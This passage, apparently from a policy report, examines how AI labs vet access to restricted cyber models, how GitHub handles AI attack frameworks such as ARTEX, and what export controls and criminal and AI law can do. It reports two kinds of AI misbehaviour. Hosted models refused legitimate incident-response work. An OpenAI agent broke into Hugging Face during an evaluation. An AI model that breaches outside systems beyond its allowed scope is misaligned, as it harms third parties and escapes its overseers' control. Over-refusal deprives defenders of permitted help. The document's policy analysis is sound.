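OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. Individuals must be at least 18 and set up extra account security. OpenAI's contract with organisations incorporates their application answers, so a false answer is a breach. This will do little to deter criminals, but it gives OpenAI a simple reason to close the account.

In June, the terms of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* let customers test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. Customers could not resell their access, share it with clients or build it into a product. Buying other OpenAI services did not guarantee approval. Anthropic is more flexible about clients, since a security firm can use its model on their behalf once Anthropic has approved that service.

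Even approved customers do not all get the newest model at once. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the company's latest restricted model on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model went first to selected members of Daybreak Red. The model developed working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. A single dishonest customer could do more harm with a more capable model, which probably explains why OpenAI limited the first release.

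### Who misses out, and who decides

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Two of the launch partners were security companies, and their smaller competitors had commercial as well as security reasons to want access.

Small organisations, independent researchers and poorer countries are the most likely to go without access. They still benefit from fixes to widely used software, because everyone who installs a Firefox update gets Mozilla's repairs. But those fixes do not protect a tax system that a local contractor wrote for a ministry, or a clinic's badly configured server.

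Anthropic doesn't approve individual researchers for penetration testing or exploit development. It also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the applicant to hand over access. This precaution is sensible where a government spies through local companies, but it may also lead Anthropic to turn away an honest defender because of the country they work in.

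OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Subsidies lower the price, but a clinic with no security staff has nobody to use the model and would gain more from a product that delivers finished patches.

A private company also decides who may use the best defences, which is uncomfortable. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. But the order of 12 June weakens the case for leaving the decision to government, since it came without specific reasons and cut off everyone. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. It also says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a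 transparent process set out in law.

Vetting fails if someone steals an approved account. ARTEX users already hunt for ordinary model accounts, and an approved one would be worth more to them because it has fewer safeguards. This is why Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher tiers and normally keeps records of what members do. From 15 December it will also stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access. None of these measures would help if someone stole the model's weights.

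Defenders complain most often that the models refuse legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates across the leading models. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told CSO that, in his first tests, Fable 5 passed routine incident response and forensic tasks to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that many users find its safeguards too broad. According to SecurityWeek, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no handover to the weaker model, but most sessions have nothing to do with security, so a security analyst could still run into the safeguards every day even if the figure is accurate.

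### The Hugging Face dispute

In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Checking customers' identities could not have prevented this, because the agent belonged to OpenAI. But Hugging Face's investigation revived the argument over whether defenders need unrestricted models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading hosted AI models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

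Hugging Face did not use this experience to argue for removing the safeguards. The company wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and passed its complaint to the providers. It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. Its chief executive later called for "radical transparency", including publishing the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources for defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

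Hugging Face only needed a model that would read attack records, and vetted access should cover that use. OpenAI's June terms permitted malware analysis, and Anthropic's Defense Access now includes incident response. Hugging Face does not say whether it had applied to either company. Defenders need approval in advance because even a two-day review is too slow during an intrusion.

For Hugging Face, another advantage of GLM-5.2 was that no attack data or stolen credentials left its own systems. Approval to use a hosted model would not have provided this. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, although it plans to let eligible organisations store the data themselves. A defender with sensitive evidence may therefore prefer an open-weight model even if no hosted model would refuse the work. But running a large open-weight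 model requires expensive hardware, and a small firm may find it easier to get approved in advance than to keep that hardware ready.

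## GitHub: what a code host allows and removes

Anthropic could vet the users of Mythos Preview before anyone else had a copy. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, can normally act on an attack framework only after people have started copying it, but unlike the framework's author, it can disable their forks.

### What a host can and can't reach

| Measure | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Require a login | Only people with a GitHub account can open the repository | The code, for anyone who registers |
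| Disable one repository | Nobody can view or download that copy | Every fork of it |
| Disable the whole fork network | Blocks the original and all its forks together | Mirrors that people uploaded separately |
| Close an account | Takes down everything its owner published | Copies in other people's accounts |

None of these measures affects a copy on someone's own disk or on another site, such as GitLab. GitHub can act against a mirror on its own site only after finding it.

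A copyright case from November 2026 shows how much GitHub can disable at once. *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* (Van der Sar) describes a complaint about a free program that unlocks the paid features of an app for cheating in video games. The complaint listed only four files, but GitHub's policy lets it act against a whole network of forks if the network has more than 100 repositories and the complainant alleges that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent. GitHub did so, affecting 102,000 repositories, more than twice as many as its copyright takedowns had affected in all of 2025.

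The English translation of ARTEX had far fewer forks than that, so their number is no technical obstacle to removing them. The difficulty is finding grounds for removal. A copyright complaint would help little if the author gave everyone permission to copy the code, so GitHub would have to rely on its own rules about attack tools.

### The Exchange exploit of 2021

Those rules grew out of a dispute in March 2021. Microsoft had just released emergency patches for four flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and attackers were breaking into unpatched servers. On 10 March a researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a flaw) on GitHub for one of the four flaws, known as ProxyLogon. GitHub removed it within hours.

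Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) reports that GitHub told Jang the code broke its acceptable use policies. Jang said he had deliberately left in errors that would make it crash. The news site BleepingComputer reported that slight changes would make it work, so the errors might have stopped a beginner but not a competent attacker.

Reutemann (2021), in *Critics fume after Github removes exploit code for Exchange vulnerabilities*, quotes an Ars Technica report that attackers had infected as many as 100,000 servers. According to the report, critics accused Microsoft of censoring research that harmed its interests, and some pledged to remove their own work from GitHub. One critic, Dave Kennedy of the security company TrustedSec, objected that Microsoft had already patched the flaw. This objection is weak because a patch protects only the organisations that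 have installed it.

The accusation of self-interest is harder to dismiss, although SecurityWeek notes that GitHub had also removed exploits for other companies' products. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) reports that copies of the code remained on GitLab after the removal.

GitHub asked for public comment on new rules in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), published on 29 April. The draft would have banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks". GitHub softened the draft after researchers commented. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), published on 4 June, explains that readers could have taken the earlier language as hostile to dual-use projects. The final version explicitly permits these projects and lets users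 appeal against restrictions.

The draft would probably have allowed GitHub to remove an exploit that attackers were using anywhere, while the final version depends much more on whether they are using GitHub itself to carry out the attack. Jang's code would probably have stayed up under the final version, since attackers were already breaking into Exchange servers without it.

### The current rule, applied to ARTEX

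GitHub's rules were still narrowly worded on 26 July 2026, the day ARTEX came out. GitHub forbids using its site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", such as distributing malicious programs from it or controlling infected machines through it. It allows dual-use code and writes, "We assume positive intention".

GitHub makes an exception for "rare cases of very widespread abuse of dual-use content", when it may restrict a project to disrupt an attack that uses the site to deliver malware or exploits. It usually just requires a login, and removes the project only as a last resort. The restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub states that they are not meant to purge the code or its copies permanently.

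A login requirement will stop malware on a victim's computer from automatically downloading its next component from a public GitHub address, which is the problem GitHub had in mind. It would hardly delay a person who wants a copy of ARTEX, because registering is free, though it could give GitHub a record of which accounts had opened the project.

Intruders have widely abused ARTEX, but they run it on their own servers, and no public evidence shows that it depends on GitHub during an attack. GitHub could therefore leave the copies up without breaking its own rule.

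The definition of "technical harms" is also narrow. It covers overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service and data loss. It does not list theft of information, though GitHub might count that as data loss. Copying a foreign ministry's files without damaging anything might therefore fall outside the definition. Much of the known activity with ARTEX and Cairn was espionage or theft.

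GitHub is stricter with some other AI tools. It bans projects designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and judges each project partly by how its developers configure and market it. It could write a similar rule for attack frameworks, but honest testers want much the same features as criminals. Judging frameworks by their marketing would mostly lead developers to add a disclaimer. GitHub already recommends disclaimers for potentially harmful research, and CyberStrikeAI's notice about authorised use did little to stop attackers.

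### Three decisions in 2026

In May 2026 GitHub banned a researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse, who had published six exploits for Windows flaws without waiting for Microsoft to patch them. *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* (Tom's Hardware) reports that attackers had used at least three of the six, and that GitHub did not specify its reasons. According to Notebookcheck (2026), the researcher moved to GitLab, which suspended the new account within days for hosting weaponised exploit code. The researcher then published only on a personal blog.

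Reinhardt, in *GitHub banned the researcher dropping Windows zero-days*, thinks the ban was probably within GitHub's policy because attackers were using the exploits. That seems too generous to GitHub. The policy's exception applies only when attackers use GitHub to deliver the code, and GitHub normally responds by restricting the project rather than banning its author. GitHub may have relied on a different rule, but nobody can check that without knowing its reasons.

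In October vx-underground, which collects malware for researchers to study, said that GitHub had banned its malware archive. GitHub's rule permits research collections, but attackers could also use an archive of working malware to deliver files to victims. GitHub does not appear to have explained this ban publicly either. It may have applied the malware rule correctly, acted under another rule, or made a mistake.

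Copies of ARTEX stayed up, and one of the distributors Cox interviewed refused to take theirs down. GitHub can remove the copies without a distributor's consent, but it seems to have made no public statement about them. Even if GitHub has tightened its rule since July, it had not enforced the tighter rule against the popular English translation by late November.

*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports findings by Microsoft's own researchers, so Microsoft knew about the misuse by then. GitHub was hosting copies of a program that intruders were using to search its customers' projects for passwords and keys. This is some evidence against the theory that Microsoft has GitHub remove whatever harms Microsoft's business. More likely, GitHub allows the copies because it regards ARTEX as a dual-use tool. The Windows exploits could also be called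 dual-use, but no patch was available when their author released them, so publication was more dangerous.

### Enforcement after a decision

A stricter rule would help only if GitHub found the copies and acted quickly. Successful Software's *Github has not removed malicious imitation software after 3 weeks* (2026) describes a poor response. A software seller reported a fake version of its product on 31 August, and a colleague's scan of the download produced many malware warnings, but the project was still online on 24 September. The first report complained of imitation, which may have put it in a slower queue than a report of malware, but three weeks is still a long time. After its author withdrew ARTEX, roughly 3,000 new consoles appeared every three weeks.

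GitHub can also miss attackers who use the site in ways it plainly forbids. *GitHub History Exposes Two Years of Chinese Espionage Orders* (Arghire, 2026) describes Chinese-speaking spies who controlled malware from public repositories and targeted victims in 23 countries. A renamed fork of ARTEX is harder to recognise as malicious than a repository full of orders to infected computers.

### For and against removal

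The best reason for GitHub to remove a framework is that many people would never look for it elsewhere. The English translation of ARTEX had thousands of stars, which help newcomers find it and suggest that it works. A replacement would start with none. Users would also have to check whether the new copy was genuine, a concern given the backdoored package on Docker Hub. Removal would probably deter beginners most, since state-backed groups have their own copies and would not be put off by a day's search for another.

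The maintainers of popular forks could continue on another site, but they would have to bring their users with them.

Removing exploit code also hurts defenders. Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that removing the Exchange exploit prevented researchers from analysing it while attackers kept breaking into servers. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) makes a similar case for leaving exploit code online, since researchers use it to build tools that detect malware. Tavis Ormandy, then of Google's Project Zero, conceded during the 2021 dispute that sharing tools with professionals also means sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits were greater.

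This argument is strongest in the first days after a release, when few defenders have seen the code. By November, security companies had many copies of ARTEX and could have shared them privately. They would still have found it harder to follow new forks, and small organisations left out of that sharing would have lost the most.

Another objection is that copies move to places where defenders are less likely to see them. Reinhardt reports that people had mirrored the Windows exploits on other sites and were trading them on the messaging service Telegram before GitHub acted. Defenders can easily follow one researcher's blog, but private chat groups are much harder to monitor. Public repositories also preserve evidence, and the spies Arghire describes left two years of orders for researchers to read. However, the victims would surely have preferred GitHub to stop the spies sooner.

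Removal looks most useful soon after release, before many people have copies. But GitHub has the least evidence of misuse then, so it would more often remove tools that would have done little harm. Removing the main forks of ARTEX in late 2026 might have kept some beginners from using it, but it would have done little about the groups behind the best-documented intrusions.

### Evidence on the effect of a host's removal

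No published data isolate how removal by a code host affects the use of an AI attack framework. The number of ARTEX consoles surged after the author withdrew the framework, while GitHub left other people's copies online. ThreatBook's withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI was also the owner's decision.

The closest evidence comes from Movix, a streaming site whose operators shared its code on GitHub. Van der Sar's *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns* describes what happened each time a French anti-piracy group complained.

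| GitHub's action in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 26 March: blocked the first repository | The same account had posted another by 14 April |
| 14 April: blocked the second | A new account appeared two weeks later, with the code online by early May |
| 23 September: blocked the third | Another account posted a copy within a day |
| 13 November: blocked forks of the third | The copy from September stayed online, with an update on 15 November |

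GitHub acted within a day of each complaint, far faster than it handled the fake software. But the April removal kept the main copy offline for only two or three weeks, and the September one for less than a day. Nobody complained about the third repository until September, so it stayed up for more than four months. The takedowns forced the project to rebuild its audience, and the newest copy had only 21 forks by mid-November. There is no way to tell how many it would have had without the takedowns, because there is no similar project that GitHub left alone to compare it with.

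The number of visible copies fell much more for the game-cheating app. The developer deleted the four files, and the project was soon back online with about 1,100 forks, roughly 1% of the earlier number. But users had needed a fork to build the program, so many may still have had a finished copy on their own computers.

Both cases involved copyright, and people who want a streaming site or a cheaper game app may behave differently from people who want to break into networks. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that GitHub has published 2025 figures on restrictions, appeals and reinstatements. Those figures count GitHub's decisions but don't show whether people found the code elsewhere.

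If GitHub blocked only the English translation of ARTEX, and the number of new English consoles then fell without a similar fall in Chinese ones, that would be good evidence that the block had worked.

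## Export controls and other law on publishing attack code

GitHub controls only its own site, but a government can regulate every author, company and host within its reach. Governments have mostly used two kinds of law against attack software: export controls, which restrict who may receive it abroad, and criminal law, which punishes people who use it or supply it to criminals. Neither clearly stops someone from publishing an AI attack framework for free.

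### How intrusion software came under export control

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement between countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. It had 42 members in 2021, according to *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools* (2021). The members agree on a common list of controlled items, but the agreement is a political commitment, not a binding treaty, according to Steptoe's *Cybersecurity community beware US finally enacts intrusion software rule*. Each country writes and enforces its own rules. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, note that no member can veto another's exports, and that China, Israel and Brazil had not joined.

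In December 2013 the members added items related to "intrusion software", which is roughly software that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how its programs run. The new controls were partly a response to repressive governments buying surveillance products. They covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

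The European Union soon adopted the controls. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, which proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The bureau received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register (2022), the main objections were that the wording was too broad and technically inaccurate, that licences would burden ordinary security work, and that the control on technical knowledge could cripple research. For example, a researcher might have needed a licence to explain privately to a foreign company how to exploit its product, but could have published the same explanation without one.

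The digital rights group Access Now reviewed sales brochures and technical documents and concluded that the controls covered only a narrow subset of systems. That may well have been a fair reading of the international text, but a researcher who faces penalties for misreading a vague rule has good reason to assume it is broad.

The United States dropped the draft and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members narrowed the software entry to tools for "command and control", creation or delivery. They also exempted technical knowledge shared to fix a flaw or respond to an attack, and products that only deliver basic software updates. The next American version, in October 2021, drew just 12 comments. It took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision, and the bureau made final changes that May.

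The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain how the rule applies in practice.

| What someone in the United States does | Treatment under the intrusion software rule |
|---|---|
| Publishes an attack tool for anyone to download | Not covered |
| Privately sends an exploit to a foreign software maker | Not controlled |
| Tests a foreign client from a server in the United States | Not an export |
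| Sells a controlled tool to a bank abroad | Usually no licence needed |
| Sells a controlled tool to a Chinese government agency | Licence needed |

The exception for banks and other favoured customers does not apply if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool without the system owner's permission. Many commercial testing tools contain encryption and fall under older encryption rules. In 2022 the bureau added the same restriction to those rules so that sellers could not avoid it by adding encryption to a product.

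### Why publication takes code outside the control

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts software that is "in the public domain", which it defines as software available without restrictions on sharing it further, even if it is copyrighted. The EU's list has the same exemption, as EU Monitor shows, and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records no change to the general notes that contain it. American export rules do not cover publicly available software either, although authors must notify the government about some published encryption code.

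Publishing a tool can therefore remove it from the control. Suppose an American company owned CyberStrikeAI and offered a closed edition to verified foreign customers, as ThreatBook does. If the product fell under the rule, the company would have to check each customer and might need a licence for some. It could avoid both requirements by publishing the same code for anyone to download, including the customers it would have turned away.

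Practical reasons support this exemption, though it looks perverse. Nobody can check anonymous downloaders the way a seller can check a named customer. Without the exemption, researchers might need permission to publish ordinary security work. In the United States, a stricter rule would also face a constitutional challenge, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the right to free speech protects source code. That protection has limits, so a narrow restriction might survive.

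Even without the exemption, the American rule might not have covered ARTEX. The rule applies to software specially designed to direct intrusion software, but ARTEX directs AI agents that mostly use ordinary commands and existing security tools, and officials would have to decide whether that counts. The rule also covers exports of software but not services, so a company could run a framework on its own American servers and sell the results to foreign customers.

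### Punishing use and punishing supply

Criminal law can reach a person who publishes a tool even when export law doesn't, but how easily depends on the country.

| Law | What it punishes | Intent or knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Mainly unauthorised access and damage | An author must usually have conspired with an intruder or intended to help one |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining a tool for computer crime | Intent that someone commit an offence with it or, for a supplier, belief that this is likely |
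| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Making, obtaining or distributing programs intended for certain computer crimes | Preparation for such a crime |
| Chinese Criminal Law, Article 285 | Supplying tools made specially for intrusion, or other tools to intruders | For an ordinary tool, knowledge of the crime |

Section 202c alarmed German security researchers when it took effect in 2007. The developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped working on it because of the law, and others took over the project abroad. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court read the section narrowly. It held that the developer must have made the program for crime, not just made one that could be used for it, and that this purpose must be visible in the program or in how the developer offers it. An author who presents a framework as a tool for authorised testing therefore has a reasonable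 defence in Germany, unless other evidence contradicts that description.

The British test could be harder on people who distribute copies than on the original author. An author who published a framework before any misuse could plausibly say they expected testers to use it. Someone who still offers it after the FBI's alert can less plausibly deny that criminals are likely to use it too. Guidance for England and Wales softens the rule by having prosecutors consider whether the author developed the tool primarily for crime and whether it has many legitimate users. A court would still have to decide how likely misuse must be when a supplier has thousands of unknown users.

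Authors who have gone to prison generally did much more than publish dual-use code. An American wrote NanoCore, which lets its user control another person's computer remotely, and sold it on a hacking forum. He admitted that he intended some customers to use it illegally, and a court sentenced him to 33 months in prison in 2018. That year a British court jailed a man for two years for selling services that helped criminals hide malicious programs from antivirus software. Their sales gave prosecutors evidence of how both men marketed their products and whom they supplied.

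There seems to be no comparable conviction for publishing Metasploit, Mimikatz or a general-purpose AI framework, or for maintaining a fork of one. Autumn-27 has denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX. Greig reports that the developer has been identified as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, so anonymity may no longer be the main obstacle to prosecution. Foreign prosecutors would still need evidence of intent, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

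China could act under its own laws. Besides Article 285, rules from 2021 forbid publishing tools made specially to exploit software flaws and endanger networks, and restrict sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners. These rules could apply to Autumn-27 or ThreatBook, but much would depend on whether officials regarded a testing framework as "specially" made for attacks. No public report shows that officials have used them against either. Some of the best-documented users of ARTEX work in China's interest, which may make officials less willing to prosecute.

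### How AI law treats open weights

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world who make a model available in the EU. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, includes cyberattacks among the risks to assess.

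De Gregorio, writing before the code was final, found the open-source exemption ambiguous. If "open source" requires publishing training data, most open-weight models would not qualify, while a looser definition might let dangerous models escape scrutiny. The first problem seems smaller than he suggests, because the Act's exemption for models requires public weights and information about the design, not the training data. The second remains for dangerous models trained with too little computing power to meet the threshold. The European Commission can also classify a model by its abilities, but this helps only if somebody tests the model in time.

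Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. An order before release could keep the weights private. A later order could stop the developer and European hosts from distributing the model, but could not delete the copies people already have. The Act does even less to restrict a framework such as ARTEX, because it exempts most free and open-source AI systems and does not list penetration testing as a high-risk use.

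American policy has mostly encouraged open weights. An export rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, just as the Wassenaar list exempts published software. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a newer bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

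The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on those risks on 20 November 2026. According to the report, an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, in September and found that it could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. If so, defenders had a lead of only about five months before a comparable model was free to download. An American developer has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a Chinese rival, but the US standards agency also ranked the model as the most capable open-weight one for cyber tasks. The committees put the computing cost of removing the model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

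Zhipu was already on a Commerce Department list that restricts American exports to it. The listing may make it harder for Zhipu to get computing hardware, but it doesn't prevent the company from publishing a model.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal use must respond with steps such as warning the user or suspending the service, and must also keep records and report the use. DeepSeek could therefore have a duty to act against an attacker in China who uses its hosted model, but the rules give it no way to monitor a downloaded copy. It is also unclear whether Chinese officials would insist on action when the victims are foreign.

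### Proposals since the ARTEX alerts

No sanction, criminal charge or bill aimed specifically at ARTEX or its author seems to have become public by 6 December 2026. However, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported that day that American officials thought hackers tied to China had probably used ARTEX against both agencies. The FBI had issued its first alert only three weeks earlier, and charges can take years to prepare.

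Congress has concentrated on AI models and their developers. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The ban would address the risk of depending on a Chinese supplier, but attackers could still use DeepSeek. Defenders could lose access to useful models, such as the Z.AI model Hugging Face used to investigate its own break-in. An American open-weight model could replace it, but attackers could download that too.

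Other proposals could affect attackers indirectly. The committees say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill to help American companies resist it. If distillation explains much of the Chinese developers' progress, stopping it could give defenders more time before attackers have an equivalent open model.

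An earlier bill, introduced on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill was a response to the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agent. Like the government's order against Fable 5 in June, such a shutdown could work quickly on a hosted model but not on downloaded copies.

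Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may also offer no clear answer on whether an AI developer breaks the law when its own agent attacks someone. In November, 26 members of the House, including seven Republicans, formed a group to work on AI safety legislation. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers the Republican membership notable because the White House has firmly opposed regulating AI.

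### Whom the law deters

Critics argue that legal controls deter defenders more than attackers. The draft rule of 2015 and the early years of section 202c support this view. Honest researchers read the law and can lose their careers over a mistake, while intruders have already decided to break a more serious law. But the evidence is mostly about what researchers feared or gave up, and nobody has measured how many attacks the rules prevented.

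Law can change what companies do even when it can't recall published code. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. GitHub removed the service's code and suspended developers' accounts without waiting for a court to find that the code was illegal. Other people reposted the code, and GitHub restored the original in September after the Treasury explained that Americans could still view and copy it. The sanctions quickly changed how a large host behaved, but they also led it to remove material that people were allowed to read, and copies survived.

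Sanctions on the seller of ARTEX PRO would probably do less damage to research than a ban on publishing code. They could cut the seller off from American payment companies and hosts while leaving researchers free to study the public version. Court orders have already helped take down servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, and a similar order could cover servers used in ARTEX attacks. Either measure would work best against people who depend on American or European companies. Neither would have much effect on an operator who pays a Chinese cloud company to run the framework and DeepSeek to supply the model, unless China also acted.
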